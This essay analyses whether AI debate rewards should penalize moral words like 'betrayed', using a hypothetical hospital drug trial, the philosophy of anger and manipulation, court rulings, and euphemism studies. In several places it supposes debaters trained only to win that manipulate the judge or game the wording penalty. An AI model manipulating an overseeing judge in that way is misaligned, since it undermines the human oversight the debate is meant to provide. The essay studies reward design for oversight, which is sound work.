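Young and Sanders's objection mostly doesn't apply to the debaters, which are often copies of one model and didn't grow up in communities that taught them a less respected way of speaking. MacLachlan objects that a norm of impartiality favours whoever is least affected by the subject, but it wouldn't favour either debater here, because neither was in the trial. Young's warning against mistaking calm for objectivity still applies, since a judge can make that mistake about any speaker.

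### The critics of anger

Several philosophers think anger deserves its bad reputation. According to Srinivasan, Martha Nussbaum argues that anger involves a wish for payback. The angry person either falsely believes that making the offender suffer will undo the harm or has a morally suspect wish to lower the offender's standing. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (2023) describes the same objection as the charge that anger involves distorted moral priorities or irrational beliefs about how to put things right. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, in which the angry person turns at once to preventing the offense from happening again.

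Srinivasan replies with the example of a friend who betrays a confidence. The person she betrayed may want her to recognise the pain she has caused, and recognising it may hurt her. But he wouldn't be satisfied if she broke her leg instead. If this is a common form of anger, as it seems to be, a wish for payback isn't essential to anger.

Glen Pettigrove objects to moral anger by citing psychological studies in which it distorts people's judgment on matters unrelated to its cause. He writes that someone who is angry about work is more likely to come home and kick the cat, and also more likely to believe that the cat deserves it. With Koji Tanaka, he argues that anger is seldom accurate, because it tends to make people see slights in innocent behaviour. Tanesini accepts the findings but points out that defenders of anger such as Lorde want people to train it, and says she knows of no experiment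 on whether political activism makes anger more accurate. Srinivasan answers that any loss of accuracy has to be weighed against what anger reveals, and that nobody has settled which outweighs the other.

Pettigrove has the stronger argument here when the angry person also has to decide the question. A judge furious with the hospital might overlook the 200 lives, or start thinking about punishment when the question is only whether the hospital acted wrongly. But his evidence concerns people who are already angry. It doesn't show that reading "betrayed" in a twenty-word sentence makes a judge angry enough to reason badly, and we can't assume it would affect an AI judge that way.

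### Whose grievance is it?

In the hospital case, the patient who died has the gravest complaint, and Debater A doesn't share it. Nobody secretly gave A a drug, and if A writes "betrayed", the immediate explanation is that training has rewarded winning. Srinivasan's second step requires the angry person to be angry because of the wrong itself. Fakhoury (2021) rejects this requirement in *Oppositional Anger*, arguing that anger at injustice can be apt even when the person's reason for it doesn't match the fact that justifies it. Even if Fakhoury is right, there has to be some anger to assess, and a debater that will argue whichever side it is assigned shows little sign of any.

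So the penalty does A no affective injustice. A doesn't have to choose between an apt response and its own interests, because no one has reason to think it has such a response to suppress when it drops the word. A doesn't suffer claimant injustice either, because it is only reporting that other people have a claim. It has no standing to demand an acknowledgment from the hospital, and the judge it is speaking to has done nothing to the patients.

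Lorde's speech may also count against outrage from an AI debater. When a white woman asked her how they could deal with their anger, Lorde turned away and told her audience, "I do not exist to feel her anger for her." She also objected to the expectation that black women use their anger only in the service of other people's learning. A debater that imitates a victim's anger to win uses it for a purpose the victim never chose. Lorde's point about listening still applies to the judge, who may focus on A's tone to avoid an unwelcome conclusion about a hospital she trusts.

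The arguments about grievance do apply when real people depend on what the debater says. Suppose a hospital used AI debates to review complaints, and a widow wrote that the doctors had betrayed her late husband. A debater trained under the penalty might leave out the word "betrayed". The victim Srinivasan describes can at least choose between expressing her anger and protecting her interests. The widow would lose that choice because of how the debater was trained, perhaps without knowing it.

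The widow might not mind having her case put more calmly. People hire lawyers partly for that reason, and according to Srinivasan, Baldwin believed he served justice better by writing in a way that went beyond his rage. But Baldwin made that decision himself. The widow's interest in deciding for herself is a reason to let her words into the debate, but it doesn't require letting debaters freely use moral language of their own.

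One way to do this would be to exempt accurate quotations from people involved in the case. OpenAI already makes a similar exception to its rule against subjective terms. A could then quote the widow without a deduction, and B could check the quotation against the file. The exemption would tempt debaters to search the file for the angriest sentence, though B could also quote the families of patients saved by the trial's results. But the dead man never learned that he was in a trial, so he left no complaint to quote. To tell the judge that the hospital betrayed him, A would still have to use its own words and take the deduction.

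## The case for penalizing only unwarranted moral language

Under a blanket penalty on moral language, Debater A loses points for telling the judge that the hospital "betrayed" the patient who died, even though both sides agree that the hospital secretly enrolled him in the medical trial. A would lose the same number of points if the patient had signed a consent form. On the middle view, A should lose points for the word only if the patient had signed.

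To penalize only unwarranted moral language, someone has to decide when moral language is warranted, meaning that it is about something real and is proportionate to it. Most of the philosophical work on this question is about anger, but it carries over fairly well to AI debate because the test applies to the wording, whether or not the debater feels anything. An assessor, either a person or another model, can ask whether someone who knew the facts could aptly feel what the words express.

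### Three questions about anger

In *The Errors and Limitations of Our “Anger-Evaluating” Ways*, Cherry evaluates moral anger by asking whether it is about anything, whether the wrong it is about really happened, and whether its intensity is proportionate to that wrong. Intense anger at a hit-and-run driver is proportionate, for example, but rage at a raindrop is not.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson similarly distinguish the "shape" of an emotion from its "size". Anger at a colleague who did nothing wrong has the wrong shape, and fury at a colleague who was five minutes late has the wrong size. They also warn against the moralistic fallacy, which Yao describes in *The good fit* as inferring that an emotion is inaccurate because it would be morally wrong to feel it. For example, a joke can be cruel and still be funny. In the same way, an assessor shouldn't mark down "betrayed"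 because accusations against hospitals frighten patients. That might be a good reason for a newspaper to choose another word, but it doesn't affect whether the hospital betrayed anyone.

Proportion is harder to judge than whether something happened. Tanesini points out in *Passionate speech* that a small insult can merit strong anger if it has deep symbolic meaning, because the size of a wrong doesn't depend only on its consequences. In the hospital case, an assessor who measured proportion by outcomes would notice the 200 lives saved, find "betrayed" excessive, and so settle the debate in B's favour before the judge had voted.

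Tanesini also distinguishes arrogant anger from resistant anger. People feel arrogant anger in defense of a superior status they have no right to. In her example, a white policeman takes a black woman's refusal to leave her car as a challenge to his authority, but takes the same refusal from an affluent white woman as a sign of fear. Resistant anger is a response to treatment that ranks some group as inferior, and people who feel it often demand that the wrongdoer acknowledge the wrong. For example, a woman about to chair a meeting gets angry when a participant asks her to make him coffee.

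An AI debater has no rank to defend, but its wording can still have the effects of arrogant anger. According to Tanesini, these include open mockery, pretending not to understand, and intimidation that stops others from asking difficult questions. Suppose B asks what exactly the hospital had promised its patients, and A replies that only a monster would ask. A has used indignation to avoid answering. But "The hospital betrayed 40 patients" is a claim about the case that B can dispute. An assessor should therefore check whether the language is aimed at the conduct under debate or at whoever is questioning it.

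Cherry herself doubts that people apply such criteria well. She imagines a resident of Smallville who sees New Yorkers on television marching against racial discrimination and thinks they are "too darn angry", but who says his neighbours have a right to be angry when he sees them marching about unemployment. Cherry explains part of the difference with Adam Smith's account of sympathy. We share other people's grief or joy almost as soon as we see it, but we need to know what caused their anger before we can share it, and we know most about causes close to home. She also describes "anger policing", in which people disapprove of anger simply because it is anger. A blanket penalty on moral language works the same way, since it applies to a word regardless of what provoked it. Cherry suggests that when people are politically angry, perhaps the best we can do is listen.

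Her doubts count heavily against an assessor who rates warrant by general impression. They count less against one who must cite the transcript sentence supporting each answer, although a biased assessor could still be pickier about one side's sentences.

### What makes wording manipulative

People who want to penalize heated language often say that it manipulates the judge. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness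 or regret would be appropriate.

On this definition, an emotional appeal isn't manipulative in itself. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is trying to move the listener closer to the ideal. Noggle concludes that no list of inherently manipulative methods will work, since the same method can lead people astray in one setting and help them in another. His reasoning seems to count equally against a list of manipulative words.

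But Noggle measures manipulation against the speaker's own view of what is true and appropriate. On this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does something wrong, but he doesn't manipulate anyone. This is a problem for AI debate because the protocol may assign the sides. If a debater believes that the hospital acted wrongly but has to defend it, it may be manipulating the judge even when its language is calm. Noggle also thinks manipulation is poorly suited to punishment, because outsiders can seldom tell what a speaker thought appropriate or what effect he expected to have. He would rather have people examine their own intentions, but that gives little guidance to someone designing a reward.

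Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), also refers to ideals for belief, desire and emotion. She adds that the influence makes the person fall short of them in ways that are typically, or likely, not in her self-interest. This condition suits advertising better than judging, because A can mislead a judge without harming her interests, for example about a hospital she will never visit.

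On Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also covers, manipulation doesn't require an intention to lead anyone astray. A manipulator is someone who disregards whether his method reveals reasons to the other person. A debater trained only to win would count as manipulative whether or not its accusations were true, so this definition isn't useful for separating accurate charges from false ones.

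In his work on propaganda, Jason Stanley distinguishes two kinds of emotional speech. Demagogic speech invokes an ideal to advance a goal that undermines it, as when an official appeals to patient safety to keep the records of a dangerous trial sealed. Civic rhetoric may be equally emotional, but it serves the ideal it invokes, for instance by making an audience notice people it had been ignoring. This distinction is awkward to apply to debaters because both have the same goal of winning.

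Noggle's point about direction is the most useful idea in this literature for designing a penalty. Wording can make the judge's beliefs and emotions fit the case better or worse, and an assessor can look for evidence of this in the transcript without knowing what the debater intended, if it intended anything. The designer may not need a full definition of manipulation. Barnhill has argued more recently that, for many purposes in applied ethics, it matters more to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem.

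### Testing the word "betrayed"

These criteria can become a procedure with four steps. In the hospital case, it would go roughly like this:

1. *Name the wrong.* A has to say what "betrayed" accuses the hospital of. A answers that the hospital owed its patients the truth about what it was giving them, and concealed it.
2. *Check the facts.* B accepts that the patients came for treatment and that the hospital enrolled them secretly, so the transcript supports the charge. If the file contained 40 signed consent forms, the word would fail at this point.
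3. *Compare the intensity.* The assessor looks at how the same debater describes similar conduct in other debates. If A has called a late appointment letter a betrayal, A's use of the word here shows very little. If A has kept it for serious breaches of trust, it is more likely to be proportionate.
4. *Let the opponent ask.* B can demand that A spell out any moral word, and A can demand the same of B.

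The right to demand an explanation probably matters most. A can ask B to explain "net benefit", a phrase that no list of condemning words would include. B would then have to say openly that the dead man's lack of consent doesn't change the sum, which the judge might not have noticed when B said only "net benefit". The exchange also fits the original debate game, in which the debaters narrow a dispute to a single point.

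A debater limited to twenty words has no room to explain any of them, so explanations would need their own word allowance. Designers would also have to limit how many explanations a debater can demand, or a losing debater could spend the whole debate asking for definitions of words like "patient".

### A penalty that depends on warrant

The targeted penalty changes the earlier formula in one place:

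R = W − λm(1 − w)

Here w is the assessor's estimate of the probability that the wording is warranted. The penalty equals the blanket penalty when w = 0 and is zero when w = 1.

In the earlier example, four extra flagged words per 100 raised the win rate by 8 points, and a blanket penalty outweighed that gain once λ exceeded 0.02. Now the four extra words cost only 4λ(1 − w), so plain wording is better once

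λ > 0.02 / (1 − w)

The threshold is 0.08 for wording that is probably warranted (w = 0.75) and about 0.027 for wording that probably isn't (w = 0.25). A designer can choose a value in between, such as 0.05. The penalty for the four extra words is then 5 points if they are probably warranted and 15 if they probably aren't. Since the words gain the debater 8 points either way, the debater should keep them in the first case and drop them in the second.

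The targeted penalty also works better when the judge believes false charges more readily than true ones. If w is 0.75 for accurate charges and 0.25 for false ones, the penalty for each false word is three times the penalty for an accurate one. Some value of λ will therefore remove the false charges and keep the accurate ones, provided the false ones gain less than three times as many points. With a less accurate assessor, whose estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, that limit falls to one and a half times as many points.

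The table applies λ = 0.05 to one flagged word in a twenty-word sentence. The values of w are invented. A blanket penalty would deduct 0.25 in every row.

| Word | Facts | w | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "betrayed" | Secret trial, as both sides agree | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| "betrayed" | Patients signed consent forms | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| "murdered" | Secret trial, no intention to kill | 0.05 | 0.24 |

A still loses 0.06 for an accurate word, because no assessor is completely certain, while B loses nothing for "net benefit". The scoring therefore still favors B, though less than before. A designer could waive the deduction whenever w is above, say, 0.7, or score B's calm evaluative phrases the same way as A's condemnations. This all assumes that someone or something can estimate w tolerably well, and whether software can is a separate question.

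### Does the test beg the question?

One objection is that the test is circular. As with Srinivasan's apt anger, outrage at the hospital is warranted only if the hospital acted wrongly, and the debate is supposed to settle whether it did.

Definitions of manipulation face a similar circularity. If we define manipulation as bypassing reason but allow that some appeals to emotion are rational, we have to say which ones are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is close to the question the definition was meant to answer. Noggle grants that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and he doubts that there is any objective standard.

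The formula shows how much damage this could do. Suppose the assessor sets w to her own estimate of the chance that the hospital acted wrongly. At λ = 0.05, A's penalty for "betrayed" is 0.075 if her estimate is 70% and 0.175 if it is 30%. A would receive the largest penalty from the assessor least inclined to agree, which is the unfairness Mill complained of.

Defenders of the targeted penalty can reply that the assessor should ask only whether the agreed facts would justify the word "betrayed" if A's stated principle were correct. That principle is that a hospital owes its patients the truth about what it gives them, however much good the secrecy does. The facts would justify the word, and an assessor who sides with B can say so, just as a logician can call an argument valid while rejecting one of its premises. The judge still decides whether the principle is correct. "Murdered" fails even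 this generous test, because A's principle doesn't make an unintended death a murder.

This reply works well against accusations that the facts contradict, and against words far stronger than the debater's own reasons support. It works less well in several other situations.

A debater can avoid the penalty by stating a principle that justifies whatever moral language it wants to use. If A declares that any institution that conceals anything from the public commits an atrocity, then the secret trial was an atrocity by that principle, and A isn't penalized for the word. B can attack the principle, and the judge may well find it absurd, but then the debate has corrected the exaggeration without the penalty.

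Comparing intensity across cases reopens the moral dispute, because someone has to decide which cases are similar. A will compare the trial to slipping a drug into a stranger's drink, while B will compare it to a hospital trying out a new cleaning routine without telling the patients. Anyone who can say which comparison is closer has already settled much of the debate.

Some moral disputes are about whether there was a victim at all. Two debaters arguing about whether it is wrong to kill chickens for food can agree on every fact about how the birds lived and died. Whether the word "atrocity" applies depends on whether chickens can be wronged. No agreed fact settles that, so the answer depends entirely on the debater's stated principle, and the test excludes very little moral language.

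Requiring debaters to spell out their moral words also favours wrongs that already have names. Tanesini argues that anger can alert people to a wrong before they share the concepts needed to describe it. Language models rarely struggle to find words, so this may not come up often. But a debater who had noticed something new and important about a case might explain it badly at first, and would be penalized more than one who repeated a familiar complaint fluently.

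### How courts draw the line

Trial judges regularly make decisions of this kind without first deciding the case. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of "unfair prejudice" substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "unfair" matters because any good evidence against a defendant hurts him. The committee that drafted the rule explained unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. When a prosecutor wants to show jurors a photograph of the wounds, the judge asks how much it helps prove the prosecutor's point and leaves the question of guilt to the jury. An AI debate could divide the work in the same way by having someone other than the debate's judge estimate w.

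The rule also favors admitting evidence, since it allows exclusion only when the danger *substantially* outweighs the value. A designer who used it as a model would penalize only clearly unwarranted wording.

Jurors deciding whether to sentence someone to death face an openly moral question, and American courts have found the line much harder to draw there. In *California v. Brown* (1987), a trial judge had told jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling". The Supreme Court upheld the instruction by five votes to four. The majority thought a reasonable juror would take "mere" to exclude only sympathy unconnected to the evidence. The dissenters thought jurors might well ignore all sympathy, including sympathy properly aroused by the defendant's evidence. Justice O'Connor wrote separately that the sentence should be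 a "reasoned moral response". The instruction relied on one adjective to target only unwarranted sympathy, and the nine justices couldn't agree on how ordinary people would understand it.

Later the same year, in *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a sentencing jury could hear about the grief of a victim's family. John Booth had robbed and murdered an elderly couple, Irvin and Rose Bronstein, in their Baltimore home. Before sentencing, the prosecutor read the jury a statement based on interviews with the family. It described how good the couple had been, how badly their relatives were sleeping, and the son's opinion that the killers had "butchered" his parents "like animals". The Court ruled, five to four, that using such statements violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

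The majority argued that a killer's sentence should depend on his blameworthiness, and killers often know nothing about the victim's family. It didn't want a man's life to depend on how articulate the relatives were, or on whether the victim had been a pillar of the community. It also worried that a defendant could hardly rebut such evidence, since he could rarely show that a grieving daughter was exaggerating her sleeplessness. The majority thought the family's opinions of the crime could only "inflame the jury". Justice White replied in dissent that the harm people cause affects what they deserve. A reckless driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian deserves more punishment than one who runs the same light when nobody is crossing.

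White's side won four years later in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), after two of the justices in the earlier majority had retired. Pervis Payne had killed Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter and nearly killed her three-year-old son, Nicholas. At sentencing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist all spoke well of him. The state called Nicholas's grandmother, who said that the boy cried for his mother and sister. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the jury could hear such testimony. It reasoned that sentencing had always taken harm into account, and that it was unfair to let the defendant present himself as an individual while his victims remained strangers to the jury. Defendants could still challenge evidence so inflammatory that it made the trial fundamentally unfair.

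The two decisions give some support to the circularity objection. The justices disagreed about whether grief was relevant as well as how strongly it affects jurors. To judge its relevance, they had to answer a moral question, whether harm that a killer didn't specifically foresee adds to his guilt. Justice Souter tried to reduce the gap in *Payne* by arguing that every murderer knows his victim is a unique person who probably has people close to him, but this too is an argument about what makes people blameworthy. An assessor setting w for the grandmother's testimony would have needed to take a side on that question.

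Designers of AI debates can still learn from both decisions. *Booth* suggests being most suspicious of wording that the opponent cannot answer. B can check whether the patients signed forms, but cannot rebut "every decent person weeps for these patients". The complaint in *Payne* about a one-sided rule applies to any word list that flags "betrayed" and ignores "net benefit".

*Payne* also didn't rule on *Booth*'s ban on relatives giving the jury their opinions of the crime, the defendant or the right sentence, because nobody had offered such evidence at Payne's trial. Sullivan's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Limits to Victim Impact Testimony* reports that a later Supreme Court ruling confirmed that the ban remains in force. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Victims' Families*, relatives can usually describe how the crime has affected their lives, but prosecutors can't present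 evidence that the relatives want a death sentence.

That rule restricts what witnesses say, but lawyers have more freedom to use moral words. Payne's prosecutor told the jurors that the boy's lifelong burden was part of what made the crime "especially cruel, heinous, and atrocious". Tennessee law listed that description among the circumstances that could justify a death sentence, so the moral words were part of the question the jurors had to answer. Debater A's position is similar when it argues that the hospital's secrecy was a betrayal and therefore wrong.

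The restriction on witnesses would be a bad model for the hospital that uses AI debates to review complaints. The Court confined its ruling in *Booth* to death sentences. In a complaint review, the restriction would let the widow describe her loss but not say that the doctors had betrayed her husband, and that accusation is what the debaters are supposed to examine.

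## Whether a moral claim survives restatement in neutral words

Supporters of a blanket penalty think Debater A's argument would lose only emotional force without the word "betrayed". If they are wrong, the penalty keeps something true from the judge.

### The hospital case in plain words

Here is A's sentence again, with two replacements of the same length.

- Original: "The hospital betrayed 40 patients who came for treatment, and one of them died in a trial he never chose."
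- Neutral: "The hospital enrolled 40 patients in a drug trial without telling them, and one patient died from the trial drug."
- Calm but moral: "The hospital owed 40 patients the truth, secretly enrolled them in a drug trial, and one patient died from it."

| What the sentence tells the judge | Original | Neutral | Calm but moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital kept the trial secret | Implied | Yes | Yes |
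| The trial killed a patient | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| The patients had come for treatment | Yes | No | No |
| The hospital owed them the truth | Implied | No | Yes |
| The hospital broke their trust | Yes | No | No |
| The wrong was a serious one | Yes | No | No |

The neutral sentence conveys the facts better. The original uses "betrayed" instead of stating outright that the trial was secret and that it killed the patient. With a few more words, A could also mention that the patients had come for treatment.

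More neutral words wouldn't tell the judge that the hospital owed its patients the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains the difficulty through Hume's Law, the principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". A valid argument for a moral conclusion needs moral content in its premises. If A offers only facts and concludes "wrong", the judge has to supply the missing premise herself. Most judges probably would in this case, but a judge who followed instructions to weigh only the debaters' arguments would have nothing to connect the facts to the verdict.

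Philippa Foot thought some words could bridge this gap. She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing disrespect can't consistently deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. If "betrayed" works the same way, the facts already imply the charge and A can leave the word out. The usual reply is that her reasoning would also force anyone who admits that a dance is an overt sexual display to condemn it as lewd, yet plenty of people accept that description and refuse to condemn the dance.

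How much a blanket penalty harms an argument depends heavily on which words it covers. If it covers only a few condemning words, A can still write "owed" and loses only the ideas of broken trust and seriousness. A penalty on every moral word would also rule out "owed", and A could no longer express the reason for thinking the hospital did wrong.

### Taking "cruel" apart

Whether A can express the rest in other words depends on how thick terms such as "cruel" and "betrayed" combine description with evaluation. R. M. Hare held that the two are separate. On a simple version of his view, calling an act "cruel" describes it as deliberately causing suffering and, separately, condemns it. Hare noted that someone might enjoy an act for its cruelty, which suggests that a person can accept the description without the condemnation.

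Hare's view supports the penalty. On that view, A can describe what the hospital did and then call it "wrong", which the short list allows. This takes more words but gives the judge the same information.

John McDowell and Bernard Williams denied that we can neatly separate a thick term into a neutral description and an evaluation. If a neutral description fitted all and only the cruel acts, someone with no idea why people object to cruelty could learn it and apply "cruel" correctly to new cases. McDowell thought such a person would soon make mistakes. A surgeon may knowingly cause pain without being cruel, while a host who mimics a shy guest's stammer causes no physical pain and is cruel. We can revise the description to cover both cases, but we know how to revise it only because we already understand cruelty. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas, whose work is covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia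 of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, compare "brutal" and "bad" to "red" and "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but we can't define "red" as "coloured" plus some other feature.

If McDowell and Williams are right, A loses something by using neutral words, though perhaps less than it first appears. Their argument is about everything that counts as a betrayal, but A has to describe only what happened at one hospital, and it can do that without a general formula. A can't, however, say in neutral words that the secret trial belongs with other betrayals, such as a lawyer selling a client's secrets, and is wrong for the same reason. This loss matters in a moral debate because people often decide a hard case by comparing it to an easy one. A could still describe the lawyer's case and hope that the judge sees the similarity.

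Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defend separation against this argument by putting more evaluation into the analysis. On their account, a courageous act is good and involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm, and this is what makes it good. An outsider who didn't know which goals were worth the risk would misapply "courageous", just as McDowell predicts. Yet the word can still be separated into a description and general moral words such as "good". This saves Hare's idea but gives the penalty little support. A debater who spelled out "courageous" this way would use "good" or "goods" three times and "evil" once, so under a dictionary that flags those words, she would replace one flagged word with four.

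Pekka Väyrynen thinks that people convey an evaluation by using thick terms, but that the evaluation isn't part of what the terms mean. When somebody calls a show lewd, the main point is usually that it is sexually explicit, and the speaker takes the disapproval for granted. Part of Väyrynen's evidence is that people who see nothing good in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask whether she is. If the praise were part of what the first sentence asserts, it should disappear in the denial and the question. Brent Kyle's alternative explanation for the reluctance is that people who reject the ideal of chastity think nobody is chaste, so they won't even ask a question that treats it as a real possibility.

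Väyrynen's view is awkward for both supporters and opponents of the penalty. On this view, the condemnation in "betrayed" is separable from the word's meaning, as supporters hope, but it comes from shared habits of speech, so other words can acquire it. If every debater learned to write "enrolled without disclosure", judges might soon hear an accusation in that phrase too. The view also doesn't give A a ready substitute, since even a rough neutral paraphrase of a thick term is seldom available.

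The background assumption behind a moral word helps explain why the word can be hard to answer. If B replies that the hospital betrayed nobody, B disputes the charge but leaves the assumption unchallenged. Väyrynen says that a listener can bring such an assumption into the open by questioning it. The right to make an opponent spell out a moral word would let B question the assumption, and the judge would still hear the charge.

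### An account of a concentration camp

Social scientists argued about moral language long before AI debates existed. The German sociologist Max Weber held that they should understand the values of the people they study but should not, as scientists, approve or disapprove. The political philosopher Leo Strauss objected in *Natural Right and History* (1953) that, under this rule, a scholar could describe everything the guards in a concentration camp visibly did, and even analyse their motives, but could not use the word "cruelty". The result, he wrote, would be "a bitter satire", a roundabout report presented as a straightforward one.

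Strauss also says that any reader who wasn't completely stupid would see that the acts were cruel. This weakens the example as an argument against the penalty, because readers recognize the cruelty even without the word. On his account, the author misleads by pretending to have nothing more to report. A concentration camp is also about as clear a case as there could be. A judge may need more help to see what was wrong with a drug trial that saved 200 lives.

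Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, replied to Strauss in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961). He conceded that many supposedly factual descriptions of social life contain value judgments of a kind, and that the two are often hard to separate in practice. But he thought Strauss had confused two kinds of value judgment. An *appraisal* approves or disapproves of something in the light of an ideal, while a *characterization* estimates how far something is an instance of a recognised type. In Nagel's example, a vet who calls a dog anemic has used judgment, since the term has no exact boundary, but she hasn't expressed disapproval of the dog's condition. In the same way, a historian can call a guard's conduct cruel because it fits the type, without condemning it. According to Schliesser's *Ernest Nagel & Felix Oppenheim Respond to Leo Strauss*, Nagel concluded that there was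 no good reason to think the two kinds of judgment inseparable in principle. Schliesser doubts that this is still the consensus, citing the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's criticism of Nagel in a 2018 paper on the science of well-being.

Nagel's distinction counts against a word list, even though he drew it while defending value-free inquiry, which seems to support the penalty. If "cruel" can characterize an act, a scientist may use it, and so may a debater. A list provides no way to tell whether "betrayed" describes the type of act the trial was or condemns it, and in A's sentence it surely does both.

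### Mild words move people too

A neutral restatement may not be a fair baseline, because experiments on euphemism suggest that mild wording often moves people's judgments away from what the facts support. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) had 1,906 US residents evaluate actions described with either a disagreeable term, such as "torture", or a related, more agreeable one, such as "enhanced interrogation". People evaluated the actions more favourably when they read the agreeable terms. They still regarded both kinds of description as largely truthful and distinct from lies, and they thought speakers who used them were more trustworthy and moral than liars.

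Some of this effect probably arose because "enhanced interrogation" is vague, and a reader may picture something milder than what happened. Walker and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions reduced the influence of the terms but didn't eliminate it. The remaining influence matters more for the hospital debate, where both sides already agree on the facts. It suggests that "enrolled without telling them" and "betrayed" could lead a judge to different verdicts even when she knows exactly what the hospital did.

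The experiments compare two descriptions of an act with each other, so they can't show which wording distorts people's judgment. To say that "torture" makes people too harsh or "enhanced interrogation" makes them too lenient, we would first need to know how bad the act was.

Studies of business misconduct have found similar results. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* reports experiments with 3,081 participants in total, in which softer labels made bribery and fraud seem less serious. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* used six scenarios about corporate responsibility and found that euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable and also made ethical ones look better.

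A judge in an AI debate may be harder to fool than these participants. In PsyPost's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, Walker notes that the participants knew nothing about the speaker's biases or interests. A judge knows that both debaters want to win. Walker (2023) also found, in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, that Democrats and Republicans distrusted speakers who used the other party's language. But this suspicion depends on noticing that the language is loaded, and a judge who already agrees with B may not notice that "net benefit" is.

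### What newspapers called waterboarding

American newspaper coverage of waterboarding shows what can happen when writers avoid a moral word because people dispute it. In *Torture at Times*, a Harvard student paper, Desai, Pineda and colleagues (2010) searched the archives of the four largest US newspapers for waterboarding and its older names, such as "the water cure". They classified 668 articles by how the newspaper itself, rather than the people it quoted, described the practice.

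From 1931 to 1999, the *New York Times* called waterboarding torture, or implied that it was, in 44 of 54 news articles. From 2002 to 2008, after the CIA had begun using it, the paper did so in 2 of 143. The *Los Angeles Times* did so in 26 of 27 articles between 1935 and 2001, and in 3 of 63 between 2006 and 2008. *USA Today*, which first covered the subject in 2004, never called it torture in its own voice in a news article.

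Whether the *New York Times* called waterboarding torture may have depended less on the date than on which country was responsible. The paper used the word in 28 of 33 articles when another country was responsible, but in 16 of 208 when the United States was. It also used the word in only 10 of 84 articles between 1901 and 1925, when much of the coverage concerned American soldiers in the Philippines. These figures make the paper's long agreement that waterboarding was torture look weaker than Desai and colleagues suggest, but they also make its inconsistent use of the word worse.

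In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *About Freaking Time* (2014), Dean Baquet, the executive editor of the *New York Times*, explained that "torture" had a specialized legal meaning as well as an ordinary one. The Justice Department denied that the legal meaning applied, he said, so the newspaper had "avoided a label that was still in dispute". But a government has most reason to dispute the label when its own agents are accused, so a newspaper that follows this rule will tend to go easier on its own government than on others. A penalty on disputed moral words could have the same flaw, because a debater can put any word in dispute by objecting to it.

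Of the 66 *New York Times* news articles that used softer terms for waterboarding, 30 also quoted somebody who called it torture, and the paper's editorials used the word freely. This is some support for letting debaters quote moral language without a deduction. It also means the softer wording didn't hide the accusation from anyone who read to the end.

The students counted "brutal" as a negative moral term and "harsh", which the *New York Times* favoured, as a softer term that didn't necessarily imply a moral judgment. Yet the definition of "harsh" on their coding sheet included "cruel", and the definition of "brutal" included "harsh". Anyone compiling a list of penalized words would have to make the same distinction.

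Democracy Now!'s *New York Times to End Avoidance of Word "Torture"* reports that in 2014 the newspaper changed its rule and said it would use the word whenever it knew for sure that interrogators had inflicted pain on a prisoner to get information. Hare's view makes this kind of neutral test for a moral word possible, but the test has the weakness McDowell would expect. One slap would count as torture, but keeping a prisoner awake for a week might not, depending on what counts as pain.

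### Calling a member a liar

The British House of Commons restricts wording more directly. In ordinary debate, members may not accuse one another of lying or deliberately misleading the House. On 22 July 2021 Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, said that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had repeatedly lied to the House and the country. The MP in the chair, Judith Cummins, asked her to withdraw the remark. Butler refused, and Cummins ordered her to leave for the rest of the day.

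Saying that someone lied condemns him, but it also makes the factual claim that he said something he believed to be false in order to deceive. The milder wording the rule permits, such as "the prime minister's figures are wrong", drops the claim about what he believed. Butler could have kept that claim by saying that the prime minister had told the House things he knew to be untrue, but the rule forbids this too. The rule therefore restricts what members can allege as well as how they phrase it.

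The Commons can have such a rule without ruling out the accusation altogether, because a member can still make it in a formal motion, which the House can then debate and vote on. In 2022 the House used a motion to send Johnson's statements about lockdown gatherings in Downing Street to its Committee of Privileges, which concluded the following year that he had deliberately misled members. Butler had complained about different statements. An AI debate has no second procedure, so if the penalty discourages A from saying that the hospital lied to its patients, the judge may never consider whether it did.

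### Complaints in plain style

The most direct test of neutral rewriting comes from consumer finance. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite Americans' complaints about banks and other financial companies, with instructions to preserve every fact. The models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, to sound like writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three models, two of which had also done the rewriting, then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and money. Complaints in the style of college-educated or wealthier writers got slightly more generous results.

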